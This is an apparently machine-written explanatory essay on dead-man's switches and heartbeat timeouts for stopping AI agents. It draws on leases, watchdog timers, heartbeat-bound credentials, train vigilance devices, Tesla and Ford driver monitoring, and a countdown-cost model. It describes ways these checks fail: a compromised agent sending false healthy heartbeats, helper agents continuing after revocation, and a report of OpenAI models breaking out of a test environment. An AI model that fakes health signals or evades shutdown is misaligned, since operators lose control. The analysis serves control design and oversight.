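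At three losses, the formula predicts about 520 premature stops a year for this fleet, each of which leaves the other 999 agents working. The outage adds another 1,000 premature stops by stopping the whole fleet at once.

Milder clustering also makes an agent stop much sooner. Suppose the average loss rate is still 1 percent, but after one loss the next heartbeat goes missing half the time. An agent that stops after three losses in a row then lasts about 13 hours on average, instead of 1.9 years. Sotoma and Madeira (2003) pointed out in *Quality of Service of Failure Detectors in the Presence of Loss Bursts* that Chen and colleagues had used only the average loss rate, and they built a model that includes burst lengths.

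To compare failure detectors, Wang and colleagues recorded heartbeats sent between four machines in Sweden, Poland and Belgium for 24 hours at a time. In one recording, with a heartbeat sent every 10 milliseconds, 99.9 percent of the gaps between heartbeats were shorter than about 67 milliseconds, but the longest lasted 219.7 seconds. With one heartbeat a minute, a gap that long would span at least three heartbeats, enough to trigger the switch whose expected running time under the formula is 1.9 years.

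Wang and colleagues found that sending heartbeats more often helps only when the detector has to react very quickly, even though it lets the switch tolerate more losses within the same timeout. When the detector had half a second to react, sending one heartbeat every 100 milliseconds led to about 22 percent fewer false suspicions than sending one every 10 milliseconds. Chen and colleagues had noted that heartbeats behave independently only if the sender spaces them far enough apart.

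Some detectors adjust the timeout to recent delays. In Wang and colleagues' tests, the detector that most often performed best at limits of half a second or more used both a short and a long history of heartbeat arrivals. A shutdown switch that adjusts its timeout would need a fixed maximum, because an intruder could otherwise keep lengthening the timeout by delaying each heartbeat slightly more than the last.

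A shared dependency can cause much longer silences than a failed router. On October 20, 2025, Amazon's DynamoDB database became unreachable because of a fault in its network addresses. AWS, Amazon's cloud division, said engineers identified the cause at 12:38 a.m. and had restored all the address information by 2:25 a.m. The system that manages Amazon's rented servers stored the results of its regular server checks in that database. According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What caused the large AWS outage?*, the system's time-limited claims on the servers began to expire, and problems with the rental service continued for 12 more hours. Those claims recorded which servers were free and did not permit anything to run. But a hospital that sent every renewal through one database would be vulnerable to the same kind of fault, however many network lines it had.

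### Leases

Amazon's time-limited claims are leases, which Gray and Cheriton introduced for shared files in *Leases* (1989). A workstation that keeps a copy of a file gets a lease on it for, say, ten seconds. During that time, the server will not let anyone change the file without the workstation's approval. If the workstation becomes unreachable, the server waits for the lease to expire and then allows the change, without needing to know whether the workstation has crashed or lost its connection.

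The same reasoning can apply to a dead-man's switch. If the switch works and the clocks are accurate enough, the desk can conclude that the agent has stopped once the last renewal has expired, without hearing from the data center. It could then safely start a replacement.

Clock errors are dangerous if the desk's clock runs fast or the switch's clock runs slow, because the desk may then start the replacement while the old agent is still writing to the database. The opposite errors end the lease early, which wastes some working time. Gray and Cheriton's minimum requirement is a known limit on clock drift. If the lease states a duration ("90 minutes") instead of a time of day, the clocks don't have to show the same time. The issuer waits longer than the stated duration before acting, to allow for drift and the message's travel time.

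Short leases added little traffic in Gray and Cheriton's file system. A ten-second lease cut the traffic needed to keep copies up to date by 90 percent compared with checking every time, and the server's total traffic was only 4.5 percent higher than with leases that never expired. An AI agent's renewals would follow a different pattern, so these figures don't apply to agents, but they do show that a longer lease may not save enough traffic to justify a slower shutdown in an emergency.

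### Watchdogs and programs that hang

Small computers in cars and appliances often contain a watchdog timer, a counter that restarts the computer unless the program keeps resetting it. If the program hangs, it stops resetting the timer, which then runs out and restarts the computer. The timer is a dead-man's switch in which the program has to send its own renewals.

Programmers usually defeat a watchdog by accident. Processors can interrupt the main program at regular intervals to run a short routine, and a programmer may find it convenient to reset the watchdog there. Koopman (2010), in *top two mistakes with watchdog timers*, warns that this routine can keep running after the main program has hung. It then keeps resetting the watchdog, which never fires. The reset should be in the main program's loop instead. When several tasks share a processor, *proper watchdog timer use* (2014) recommends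 that all of them take part in the reset, so that one working task can't keep the watchdog from firing after another has stopped.

A windowed watchdog also fires if a reset comes too early. Microchip's *Intended Use of the Watchdog* gives the example of a program that stores a value in permanent memory, which should take four milliseconds. If the step finishes in a few microseconds, the early reset reveals that something has gone wrong. For an AI agent, the equivalent would be a minimum time between renewals, which could catch a runaway loop that renews thousands of times a second. In Compliance Magazine's *Implementing Robust Watchdog Timers for Embedded Systems* describes a further step, the challenge-response watchdog, which requires an answer to a question instead of just a reset.

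The timer also has to keep working during the fault it guards against. Engineers on the Clementine spacecraft wrote a software timeout to shut off runaway thrusters. According to Ganssle, in *Great Watchdog Timers For Embedded Systems*, the evidence suggests that the processor hung with one or more thrusters firing. The timeout hung too, and the thrusters used up nearly all the fuel before a command from the ground reset the machine. The processor had a hardware watchdog, but the project had decided not to use it, over the objections of the lead software designer.

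The interrupt mistake can also occur in AI agents. Gosmar and colleagues describe an agent that sends heartbeats from a separate thread, which runs alongside the rest of the program, and keeps reporting itself healthy while its main loop is blocked. They recommend sending heartbeats from the main loop, along with a counter that increases each time the agent completes a step, such as a model or tool call. If the agent has work in progress and the counter doesn't increase for too long, the server marks the agent as stalled.

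The agent maintains the counter itself, so the counter can reveal that the agent has hung but not that its reports are false. Gosmar and colleagues acknowledge that a compromised agent can send well-formed heartbeats indefinitely. Their draft also lets supervisors, guardrails and other agents report on an agent's health, and an operator who quarantines an agent may revoke its credential for reporting to the server. If a hospital automatically renewed permission whenever its agent reported good health, the agent would control its own dead-man's switch.

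### Heartbeats built into an agent's credentials

An agent working on a large job can start other agents and pass on some of its access. If an operator stops the main agent, the others may keep working until their credentials expire. Deochake (2026), in *Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials*, calls these zombie agents and proposes credentials that work only while the parent agent keeps sending regular signals, called heartbeats.

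When a parent creates a helper, it derives a secret key for the helper and issues a credential. The credential contains a digital fingerprint that ties the helper to its parent's heartbeat key. Every ten seconds, the parent signs the number of the current ten-second period, or epoch, and distributes the result. When the helper wants to use a service such as the prescription database, the service sends it a random number, and the helper signs that number together with its latest heartbeat. The service then checks four things:

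- The heartbeat is at most three epochs old.
- The parent's key signed the heartbeat.
- The fingerprint in the credential matches that parent.
- The helper's own key signed the reply.

The service needs only its own clock and a stored copy of the parent's public key, so the check works even if the service can't reach the hospital. When the heartbeats stop, services begin to refuse the parent's helpers, and so on down the hierarchy. The helpers' processes may still be running, but they can no longer log in.

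Deochake proves that a helper keeps its access for at most Wmax + Δh + ε after its parent stops, where Wmax is the maximum permitted age of a heartbeat, Δh is the interval between heartbeats and ε is the clock error. If these are 30, 10 and 1 seconds, the limit is 41 seconds. The limit includes Δh because a heartbeat's age is counted in whole epochs. If the parent stops just after signing a heartbeat at the start of epoch 100, and each epoch lasts 10 seconds, services accept that heartbeat until the end of epoch 103, 40 seconds later.

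The proof assumes that the service stored the parent's public key before the connection failed and that the service's clock is not far behind. It also assumes that the parent's signing key is in protected hardware. If a thief copies the key, the operator has to notify every service over the network, which the design was meant to avoid. Even with protected hardware, a compromised parent may be able to request signatures while it is still running. The 41 seconds start only after somebody notices the problem and stops the parent.

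In Deochake's design, a parent can cut off one helper by not sending it the heartbeat. This looks weak, because the same heartbeat works for all of a parent's helpers. An excluded helper that got a copy from another helper would pass all four checks.

In the tests, access ended after 39.2 seconds, within the 40-second limit. With faster heartbeats and an 8-second limit, it ended after 7.8 seconds, though one test with three levels of agents took 8.16 seconds. Deochake also ran five agents on the language model GPT-4o-mini and killed the program that coordinated them. Agents with ordinary one-hour credentials under OAuth 2.0, a common standard for giving programs access, made 175 more tool calls in 44.7 seconds and could have continued for almost an hour. Agents with heartbeat-bound credentials made 48 calls in 11.9 seconds and none after that.

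The paper's figure of zero tool calls after revocation therefore covers only calls made after the permitted window ends. For the hospital, each of the 48 calls could be a deletion. The headline 90-fold improvement is relative to one-hour credentials, and it falls to 7.5-fold relative to five-minute credentials.

Other results are more reassuring. In a hierarchy of 49 agents, stopping the top one cut off the other 48 within 16 seconds. An agent given a malicious instruction to ignore authentication errors and carry on tried ten more calls, and the services rejected them all. The checks added 0.71 percent to the running time.

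### False denials

Lost heartbeats can also lock out agents that should keep working. Deochake simulated 100 helpers over 100 epochs. The services wrongly refused 0.01 percent of attempts when the network lost 1 percent of heartbeats, 0.15 percent when it lost 10 percent, and 1.24 percent when it lost 30 percent.

Deochake attributes the low refusal rate at 10 percent loss to the fact that a helper must miss four heartbeats in a row before it is refused. But the chance of that is 0.1^4, or 0.01 percent, which is a fifteenth of the simulated rate. At 1 percent loss, the simulation recorded refusals even though no helper ever missed two heartbeats in a row. The start of each run may be the cause. If helpers begin without a heartbeat, services refuse them until the first one arrives, which at 10 percent loss would add about 0.11 percentage points over 100 epochs. The same correction roughly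 reproduces the other figures. If this explanation is right, giving each helper a heartbeat along with its credential would prevent most of these refusals.

The main simulation treats message losses as independent, so it provides little evidence about outages. With the recommended settings, a break in delivery freezes every helper after about 40 seconds, as Deochake acknowledges. In another simulation, agents passed heartbeats on to one another. When each agent had three contacts, about 11 of the 100 agents were cut off from the source, and the false-denial rate was 10.8 percent however few messages the network lost. With five contacts each, all the agents were connected and the rate fell to zero. Deochake did not test regional failures on real infrastructure.

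One proposed remedy is to send each heartbeat by two routes, which helps if the routes don't fail together. Another is to give helpers a few heartbeats in advance. At 10 percent loss, a supply of three cut false denials to 0.01 percent, but a helper that holds three future heartbeats when its parent stops can keep access for about 70 seconds instead of 40. The operator can prevent this by replacing the parent's key, but only at services that are still reachable.

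The most direct remedy is a grace period, which adds a chosen number of intervals to the permitted age. To get through a ten-minute outage, the hospital would need 57 extra intervals. But a helper whose parent had stopped could then also keep working for ten minutes.

*Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (2026), a later design for agents that copy and replace themselves, treats Deochake's credentials as a usable component when the assumptions about heartbeats and clocks hold.

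### Separate limits for outages and revocation

A grace period long enough for outages is usually too long for an emergency, so some designers set two limits. Assuncao (2026), in *Two-Clock Fail-Closed Entitlement Engine*, describes the problem in commercial software. Vendors let a program run for some days when it can't reach the license server, so a customer whose license has been revoked can keep using it for those days by staying offline. Assuncao's design keeps a grace period on the server, which each heartbeat renews, and separately limits every offline permission to 24 hours. After revocation, the customer can therefore use the program for at most one more day, however long the grace period is.

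The limit applies equally to honest customers. A program with no connection can't distinguish a vendor outage from a revoked license, so it must stop after 24 hours in both cases. A second limit can't remove that ambiguity, but it helps when some connection remains, because the server can then allow missed heartbeats from customers in good standing and reject customers whose licenses it has revoked.

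*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) limits an AI agent's extra access in two ways. The agent gets the access as a lease, which lasts up to 60 minutes for reading data and 20 minutes for changing it. While the agent is connected, services can also check whether the issuer has revoked the lease early. After a revocation, access continues until the lease expires only if the revocation can't reach the agent or service. Giving riskier actions shorter leases also makes an outage less disruptive. The hospital's agent could keep reading the old database for an hour but would lose the ability to change records after 20 minutes.

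*Ethical Hyper-Velocity (EHV)* (2026) uses a stricter rule with a single time limit. If an agent's machine has been out of contact with its approving authority for longer than that limit, the system blocks every action until contact returns. The paper acknowledges that an attacker who keeps the network down can halt all the agents in an area, and it recommends backup routes and a second site for the authority.

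| Design | Longest access when cut off | While connected | Effect of a long outage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deochake | About 40 seconds, plus clock error and any grace period | The parent can also broadcast a shutdown signal | Helpers can't log in |
| Assuncao | 24 hours | The server refuses revoked customers | The software stops |
| *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* | 60 minutes to read, 20 to write | Services can check for early revocation | The agent keeps only its basic access |
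| *Ethical Hyper-Velocity (EHV)* | One set period | The authority keeps renewing its approval | Every action stops |

The designs also need a rule for what happens when the connection returns. Under Gosmar and colleagues' draft, any message from an unreachable agent restores its status. This is reasonable for a monitoring system but would be dangerous for a shutdown switch, because an agent could resume work just by sending a message. *HearthNet* requires an agent that comes back after a crash to first fetch the current state of the system, and the root agent rejects any command that relies on an expired lease. The hospital's agent would likewise need a new renewal from the desk before it worked on another record.

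## Human decisions to renew, cancel or postpone

Automatic heartbeats don't show that anybody approves of what the hospital's agent is doing. To show approval, a person has to make each renewal, for example an engineer who presses a button every hour. People may also have to cancel a countdown or decide whether to postpone an expiry date. The mechanism then depends on how people behave after doing the same thing hundreds of times, and the best records of such behavior come from trains and cars.

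### Pedals and vigilance devices

*Waterfall*, the NSW Ministry of Transport's official investigation of a fatal train accident in Australia, describes a typical dead-man's pedal. On Sydney's Tangara trains, the driver kept the train running by holding the pedal in the middle of its travel with one or both feet, or by holding a handle in a twisted position. If the driver pressed the pedal too hard or too lightly without holding the handle, the train cut its power and applied the emergency brakes.

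This arrangement has no timeout, so it can react faster than a switch that waits for a missing heartbeat. But the pedal detects only force, so anything that presses equally hard has the same effect as an alert driver.

A vigilance device requires a train driver to take a new action every so often. Unless the driver responds in time, it shows a warning light after a set period, then sounds an alarm and finally applies the brakes. In modern versions, ordinary driving tasks also count as a response, and the timing depends on the train's speed. An unconscious driver may hold down a pedal but can't keep responding to warnings. However, these devices are slow to act, and even the fastest take most of a minute to complete the cycle. A drowsy driver may also learn to press the button without thinking.

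### The Waterfall accident

At about 7:14 a.m. on January 31, 2003, a Tangara train overturned two kilometers south of Waterfall station. It was traveling at about 117 km/h on a curve with a limit of 60 km/h. The driver and six of the 47 passengers died. Investigators found a high probability that a medical condition had incapacitated the driver shortly after the train left the station, and that the train had kept accelerating at full power. The deadman pedal did not stop the train, although it worked correctly when they tested it afterwards.

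The driver weighed about 118 kilograms. Investigators asked three police volunteers of the same height and build to slump at the controls of a simulator, then repeated some of the tests on a real train. Anyone heavier than 110 kilograms who had both feet forward on the pedal could hold it in place with the weight of their legs alone. A volunteer of the driver's build could do it with one foot. Measurements on several trains help explain this. The pedal took between 84 and 96 newtons to set, but then stayed set until the force dropped to between 39 and 54 newtons, the weight of about 4 to 5.5 kilograms. The designers had not specified a minimum for this release force.

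The State Rail Authority, which ran the trains, had known about the problem for 14 years. In November 1988, an instructor reported that the weight of a driver's legs would hold the pedal down. The manufacturer could not reproduce the effect at first, then calculated in 1991 that a driver would have to weigh more than 115 kilograms to cause it. Letters and risk assessments followed, but the investigation found no evidence that anyone had made the pedal safer.

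Routine tests did not reveal the fault. Drivers checked the pedal's basic operation every day, and every 90 days an engineer pressed it and watched for an indicator light. These tests confirmed that the pedal could detect a foot without checking what would happen if the driver collapsed. The hospital could make the same mistake by testing its switch only with an unplugged cable. That would show that the switch reacts when the signal stops, but not that the desk would stop signalling if the agent went wrong.

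Some drivers also bypassed the pedal deliberately, by wedging the handle of a signal flag between it and the desk. Investigators found matching wear marks in all 29 cars they sampled at random, and in eight cars someone had added a gum-like substance to improve the grip. Maintenance workers may have made some of the marks, and there is no evidence that the driver in the accident used a flag. Drivers had complained that the system caused injuries similar to repetitive strain, so even a conscientious driver would have had a reason to avoid it.

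The train overturned about 70 seconds after full power was applied. A study for the public inquiry concluded that a vigilance device like the one on some of the operator's other trains would have slowed it in time. No suburban train had one. The NSW Ministry of Transport still warned against relying on vigilance devices alone, because a train elsewhere might reach a dangerous speed before the device's cycle ended. A train with both a deadman pedal and a vigilance device reacts quickly if the driver releases the pedal and more slowly if the driver stops responding.

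The train also had a guard, who could have applied the emergency brakes. The guard had not been trained to recognize a speeding train and noticed too late that the usual braking had not begun.

### Attention checks in partly automated cars

Many cars now contain something close to a dead-man's switch for an AI system. Tesla's Autopilot steers within a lane and controls the speed, but the driver has to watch the road and be ready to take over. *Finding windows of opportunity* (Mueller, Gershon and colleagues, 2024) describes the system in the 2020 Model 3, which measured the turning force on the steering wheel as an indirect check on the driver's attention. When the force was too low, the car showed a gray icon of two hands on a wheel and a flashing blue light. The icon then turned red, with one short tone and later two. If the driver still did not respond, the car sounded a continuous tone,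 slowed down and made Autopilot unavailable for the rest of the drive.

The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) began investigating Tesla's Autopilot in 2021 after repeated crashes into stationary emergency vehicles. NHTSA's *Autopilot & First Responder Scenes* (2022) covers 16 such crashes, with detailed data for 11. In all 11, the car had detected hands on the wheel before impact. Nine of the drivers received no attention warning until the last minute before impact, and four of those received none at all during their final period of Autopilot use. In the crashes with video, the driver could have seen the scene ahead for an average of eight seconds.

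NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) reports a larger analysis, including 109 frontal collisions for which investigators could estimate how long an attentive driver would have had to see the hazard. The driver would have had at least five seconds in 59 of them, and more than ten in 19. Among 135 crashes with data on the driver's response, 82 percent of drivers either did not brake or braked less than a second before impact. These drivers crashed despite meeting Tesla's requirements for attention. The crashes were missed triggers, because the car kept treating input from people who were not supervising it as valid renewals.

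In *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), the report that closed its investigation, NHTSA counted at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse apparently played a role. It blamed weak attention checks combined with a system that let drivers hand over much of the driving. The figures cannot show how often the checks worked, because they leave out drivers who looked up in time and avoided a crash. Tesla also does not learn of every crash, so the crash rate is uncertain.

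Tesla recalled about two million cars in December 2023 to update their software. The new version had larger warnings and stricter checks in some situations, and it suspended Autopilot for a week if a driver repeatedly ignored the warnings. NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024) lists 20 crashes in cars that already had the update. Without the number of miles driven, it's impossible to tell from that count whether the update reduced the risk. NHTSA's test center also compared the old and new software with the cabin camera covered, and found no difference in when the warnings began. The update included an optional setting to reduce confusion about whether Autopilot was still steering, but owners had to turn it on and could turn it off again, even while driving.

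### How drivers adapt

Mueller and colleagues, from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, studied what drivers learn from the reminders. They lent a 2020 Model 3 to each of 14 people who had never used partial automation, and filmed them for a month. The drivers covered just over 12,000 miles with Autopilot on and triggered 3,858 reminders, about one every three miles. The Star's *Drivers more likely to be distracted while using partial automation tech* (2024) reports that they typically responded within about three seconds, usually by nudging the wheel.

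Over the month, the drivers spent more time looking away from the road and doing other things, and the number of first-stage reminders rose. The drivers had learned how long they could ignore the road before the warnings became unpleasant. They also responded faster and let fewer reminders escalate, so the check would have seemed to be working better if judged by those measures alone. Only 16 of the 3,858 reminders ended in a lockout.

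Many reminders also came at the wrong time. Drivers had at least one hand on the wheel during about half of them, according to the copy of the institute's press release that Wilson posted online. The sensor can't detect the light force of a resting hand, so even careful drivers had to learn to nudge the wheel. IIHS president David Harkey told reporters that drivers trained to think that "paying attention means nudging the steering wheel" will nudge the wheel.

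The study had only 14 drivers, 12 of them men, and no comparison group with a different kind of reminder, so it shows that people can adapt in this way but gives little idea of how many do. A companion study of Volvo's Pilot Assist also suggests that drivers adapt. IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* reports that drivers were much more likely to eat or check their phones with the system on, and that some did so more as the weeks passed.

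### Watching the eyes instead of the hands

Ford's BlueCruise lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on some roads and follows their eyes with a camera, which should be harder to fool than a sensor in the steering wheel. In early 2024, two Ford Mustang Mach-E cars with BlueCruise on hit stationary vehicles at more than 70 miles an hour without either driver braking, and three people died.

The National Transportation Safety Board found two weaknesses in the camera system that monitors drivers (*Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode*, 2026). A brief glance at the road reset the timer for the distraction warning, and the system could not tell whether a driver was looking at the road or at a phone held up in the same line of sight. One of the drivers was impaired by drugs or alcohol and speeding through a work zone, so a better monitor might not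 have prevented that crash.

The timer fault would matter for any renewal signal. Suppose a warning comes after five seconds of looking away. A driver who looks up for half a second in every five watches the road only a tenth of the time and never triggers the warning. The board recommended evaluating patterns of glances over longer periods. A rule that required, for example, 20 seconds of attention in every 30 would catch this driver but would also produce more warnings for people who check their mirrors often.

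| Check | What it detects | How a person can pass it without paying attention |
|---|---|---|
| Tangara pedal | Force on the pedal | The weight of unconscious legs, or a wedged flag |
| Vigilance device | A response within a set period | Pressing the button by habit |
| Autopilot, 2020 Model 3 | Turning force on the wheel | A nudge every so often |
| BlueCruise, 2022 Mach-E | Direction of the eyes | Brief glances, or a phone held in front of the road |

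NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy said both crashes would still have happened with Ford's updated version of BlueCruise, Shepardson reported. In its March 2026 report, the board called for US performance standards for driver monitoring and noted that European and insurance-industry testers already used stricter protocols.

Claims Journal's *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers* (2026) reports that Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi wrote to the transportation secretary in September about 43 videos that appear to show people asleep in moving Teslas, 17 of them from 2026. He asked whether NHTSA had tested Tesla's safeguards with the cabin camera blocked or with drivers wearing sunglasses or hats. The videos don't show how common this is, since people chose to post them. But if the drivers were asleep, the safeguards had not yet stopped their cars.

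### Renewal by habit

An hourly renewal button at the hospital would encourage similar habits. If checking the agent's records properly takes five minutes, 168 renewals would take the engineers 14 hours a week. The agent will be behaving normally at almost every renewal, so skipping the check will rarely have consequences. By Wednesday, when the agent starts reading payroll files, the engineers may be pressing the button without checking the records.

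The hospital could spend the same 14 hours on 21 reviews of 40 minutes each, one every eight hours. The engineers might then actually read the records. However, an agent that went wrong just after a review could continue for almost eight hours, even with automatic heartbeats between reviews.

The hospital could also require an answer that an engineer can find only in the agent's recent records, such as which database tables it opened in the past hour. Somebody who was asleep or pressing the button out of habit would fail this check. But a busy engineer could defeat it by writing a script to look up the answer.

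Occasional drills would at least measure how often engineers renew despite evidence of misbehavior. In each drill, the system would show made-up evidence to the engineer and record whether the engineer renewed anyway. If that happened in three drills out of ten, the best estimate would be that engineers miss 30 percent of such problems, but with so few drills the true figure could be anywhere between about 7 and 65 percent. The hospital would need many more drills, and they would have to look real, because engineers who can recognize a drill may be careful only during drills.

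### Thirty minutes to clear an alarm

In a delayed shutdown, nobody has to act until an alarm goes off, so people make decisions less often and may give each one more attention. OpenAI introduced a rule along these lines after its models broke out of a test environment. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (August 26, 2026), automated alerts page researchers and security engineers when a model does something dangerous. For the most severe alerts, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes of being paged that the alert is false.

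The rule places the burden of proof on anyone who wants to keep the system running. Responders who are still unsure when the half hour ends are supposed to stop the system, whereas with an ordinary kill switch they may keep investigating while it runs.

People, not a timer, carry out the pause. If they sleep through the alert or are still arguing when the deadline passes, the activity continues. The mechanism is therefore a kill switch with a written rule about when to use it. The Next Web's *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability* (2026) confirms that the process relied on people in early September and reports that OpenAI was working toward shutdowns that need no human action.

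### How long should the countdown be?

A simple model shows what the length of a countdown should depend on. Let q be the chance that an alarm is real, h the harm per minute while a real problem continues, and c the cost of stopping the system needlessly. Suppose that reviewers clear false alarms at a rate m, so that the chance of a false alarm still being open after T minutes is e^(−mT). If the system stops at that point unless someone has cleared the alarm, the average cost is

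qhT + (1 − q)c·e^(−mT).

The first term grows as a real problem continues. The second shrinks as reviewers get more time to prevent a needless stop. The total is lowest when another minute adds as much expected harm as it saves in needless stops, which happens when qh = (1 − q)cm·e^(−mT). Solving for T gives

T = (1/m) ln[(1 − q)cm / (qh)],

or zero if that is negative.

Suppose that one alarm in ten is real (q = 0.1), a needless stop costs $100,000, and reviewers take ten minutes on average to clear a false alarm (m = 0.1). These numbers are invented for illustration.

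| Harm per minute | Best wait | Average cost at the best wait | Average cost with a 30-minute wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 45 minutes | $5,500 | $7,500 |
| $10,000 | 22 minutes | $32,000 | $34,500 |
| $100,000 | None | $90,000 | $304,500 |

A 30-minute limit is close to the best choice in the middle row and reasonable in the top row, but in the bottom row it costs more than three times as much as stopping immediately. A company that uses one limit for all its severe alarms should worry most about the fastest-moving problems. For example, an agent that is deleting records may need to be paused immediately, while one that has only read the wrong file can wait for a review.

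In the model, an alarm also becomes more likely to be real the longer it stays unresolved, because reviewers gradually clear the false ones. In the example, this probability rises from 10 percent at the start to 50 percent after 22 minutes and 69 percent after 30. An engineer who says after half an hour that there is still no proof of a problem overlooks that the failure to clear the alarm is itself evidence of one.

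The best wait gets longer as reviewers get slower, but only up to a point. With $10,000 of harm per minute, it is about 14 minutes if reviewers take five minutes on average, and 22 if they take ten. If they take 100 minutes, the best wait is zero, because they are unlikely to clear the alarm before the harm outweighs the cost of a needless stop. It is also zero if nobody is awake to respond. A rule could therefore pause the system after a few minutes if no responder has acknowledged the page, and allow the full half hour only once somebody is working on it.

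The model assumes that reviewers never confirm a real problem before the countdown ends. If they could confirm real alarms as quickly as they clear false ones, the share of real alarms among the unresolved would stay at 10 percent. The choice would then be the same every minute, so the best policy would be either to stop at once or to wait for the reviewers however long they took. A countdown of intermediate length makes sense when real problems are harder to confirm than false alarms are to dismiss. That seems likely for an AI agent whose behavior nobody fully understands, though it may not hold for every kind of alarm.

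The table's most dangerous omission is that reviewers can cancel a real alarm by mistake. If they do this with one real alarm in five, and the agent then continues for a day before anyone notices, each mistake costs $14.4 million at $10,000 a minute. Two percent of all alarms would end this way, adding $288,000 to the average cost of an alarm, nine times the $32,000 in the table. Reviewers who see nine false alarms for every real one may come to cancel them out of habit. For this hospital, requiring a second person to approve each cancellation would probably be worth more than fine-tuning the countdown.

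### Ethereum's difficulty bomb

Somebody usually has the power to move the date of a scheduled expiry, so it may not avoid these problems even though it needs no decision on the day. The cryptocurrency network Ethereum shows how often people may use that power.

Until 2022, people known as miners added new blocks of transactions to Ethereum's record by using computers to solve mathematical puzzles. The developers planned to switch to a method that did not need miners, and feared that miners would keep the old version going to protect their income. In 2015 they therefore added a term, known as the difficulty bomb, to the formula for the puzzles' difficulty. The term doubled every 100,000 blocks, so it had no noticeable effect at first but would eventually make the puzzles so hard that new blocks would almost stop arriving.

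Ethereum's new method was not ready in time, so the developers delayed the difficulty bomb in October 2017, by which point the gap between blocks had roughly doubled to about 30 seconds. They delayed it again in February 2019, January 2020, August 2021, December 2021 and June 2022. Each time, they changed the formula to use a lower block number than the real one, which set the bomb back by months or years. The January 2020 delay came less than a month after another major upgrade, because the slowdown had begun earlier than the developers expected. Ethereum switched to the new method on September 15, 2022.

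The bomb did somewhat constrain the people running the network's computers, because a delay took effect only when they installed new software. They could not postpone the deadline just by ignoring it, and every year or two they had to choose between changing the software and letting the network slow down. But the change could be another postponement, as it was six times in a row. The history alone doesn't show whether the bomb kept up the pressure to finish the replacement or the developers simply moved the date to fit their progress.

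### Who can move the date

A deadline is weaker still if missing it has no automatic consequence. The NTSB notes that NHTSA missed its legal deadline for requiring technology to prevent impaired driving in new cars. The missed deadline did not stop any cars from working, and the agency did not have to ask for an extension.

The hospital's expiring credentials are stronger than that, because the agent loses its access at nine on the second Monday unless somebody renews it. But if the agent has copied 95 percent of the records by then, a manager who wants the job finished is likely to approve another week, and the argument for an extension will sound just as good the next Monday. If a manager grants each one-week extension with 90 percent probability, the agent will run for nine extra weeks on average.

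The hospital could let someone outside the project decide, such as a security officer who gains nothing from finishing on time. It could also make each extension half as long as the one before. If the first lasts half a week, the extensions will always total less than a week, however many the manager approves. A time lock could prevent any change to the date.

Each of these rules would sometimes stop a job that deserved more time, which is a premature trigger. The rules would need to cover new jobs as well as extensions. Otherwise, the easiest solution for a manager who runs out of extensions is to let the old credentials expire and restart the same agent with new ones.

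## Stopping the system after the trigger

When the timer on the hospital's agent runs out, the agent keeps running until another component cuts the power, ends a program or cancels a credential. That component can fail even if the clock and the renewals worked and the engineers did their jobs.

### Where to intervene

*AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), an analysis from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, sorts the possible stopping actions into intervention levels, from physical infrastructure to software and communications. Each level has an "intervention owner", the organization with technical control over the stop, which may not be the technology's developer or owner. The hospital, for example, can revoke its own database credentials but has to rely on the data center to cut the power.

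The table compares five actions. The speeds are rough estimates for an operator who has prepared the action beforehand.

| Action | Time to take effect | What continues | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut power to a server | Under a second | Other servers, and requests already sent | Data center |
| Halt the AI chips | Seconds | The agent's program, which usually runs on an ordinary processor | Data center or cloud provider |
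| End the process | Under a second if forced | Programs it started, and queued work | Whoever administers the server |
| Withdraw credentials | Seconds to hours | The process, and often its open connections | The issuer and each service |
| Isolate the network | Seconds | Computation on the isolated machines, and everything outside | Network operator |

Cutting an AI system's power or stopping its software can take longer to work than expected. Data centers have batteries and generators, so one may keep running after a government orders the utility to disconnect it. Software that manages servers often restarts any program that stops unexpectedly, so an agent can be running again within seconds unless the switch also cancels the restart.

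How quickly withdrawing credentials takes effect depends on how each service checks them. A service that checks every request with the issuer will refuse the first request after the withdrawal. Another may accept a signed credential until it expires. Many databases check a password only when a connection opens, so an agent that is already connected could keep deleting records until someone closes the connection.

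Most of these actions can be narrow or broad, and broader ones cause more collateral damage. Feldgoise and colleagues point out that a network operator can block one address or many, and that a data center can disconnect one chip or the whole site. They suggest asking where the incident comes from, which action would halt it with the least disruption, who controls that action, and how to verify the result.

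Someone using a kill switch can try to answer these questions during the incident, but with a dead-man's switch the hospital has to answer them beforehand. It could therefore program a narrow stop that widens if the agent keeps running.

Some products can already stop a system at several levels. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes Agent Kill Switch, from Salesforce's MuleSoft, which can halt a single request, a session, an agent or a company's entire account, and then blocks the agent's credentials. MuleSoft says the stop order holds even if the agent tries to evade it. An operator sends the order manually, but a timer could in principle send it too.

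The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) also recommends more than one kind of stop. Under its interim guidance of August 20, 2026, organizations should always be able to "pull the plug" on an agent immediately. Turner's *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security* reports that this may require restricting the agent's network access and cutting its connection to the model, as well as stopping its process. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* reports that the NCSC also advises running agents separately from the inference service where possible. An operator can then cut off one agent without shutting down the model for everyone else.

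Other parts of the guidance make it easier to stop an agent. If each agent has its own identity, the hospital can revoke that agent's access without locking out the staff. If credentials expire quickly, the agent soon loses access even to services that the revocation failed to reach.

### A payment, two helpers and a copy

Suppose the agent's timer expires at 9:00 on the second Monday. The agent has two helpers, one on the same server and one on another, and all three call a model that runs on chips elsewhere in the data center. At 8:58 the agent instructed the hospital's payment system to send $40,000 to a data-entry firm, and the money will go out at 9:10. On Friday the hospital also started a backup copy of the whole job at a second provider, with separate credentials and no timer.

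| Action at nine o'clock | Agent | Helper on the same server | Helper on the other server |
|---|---|---|---|
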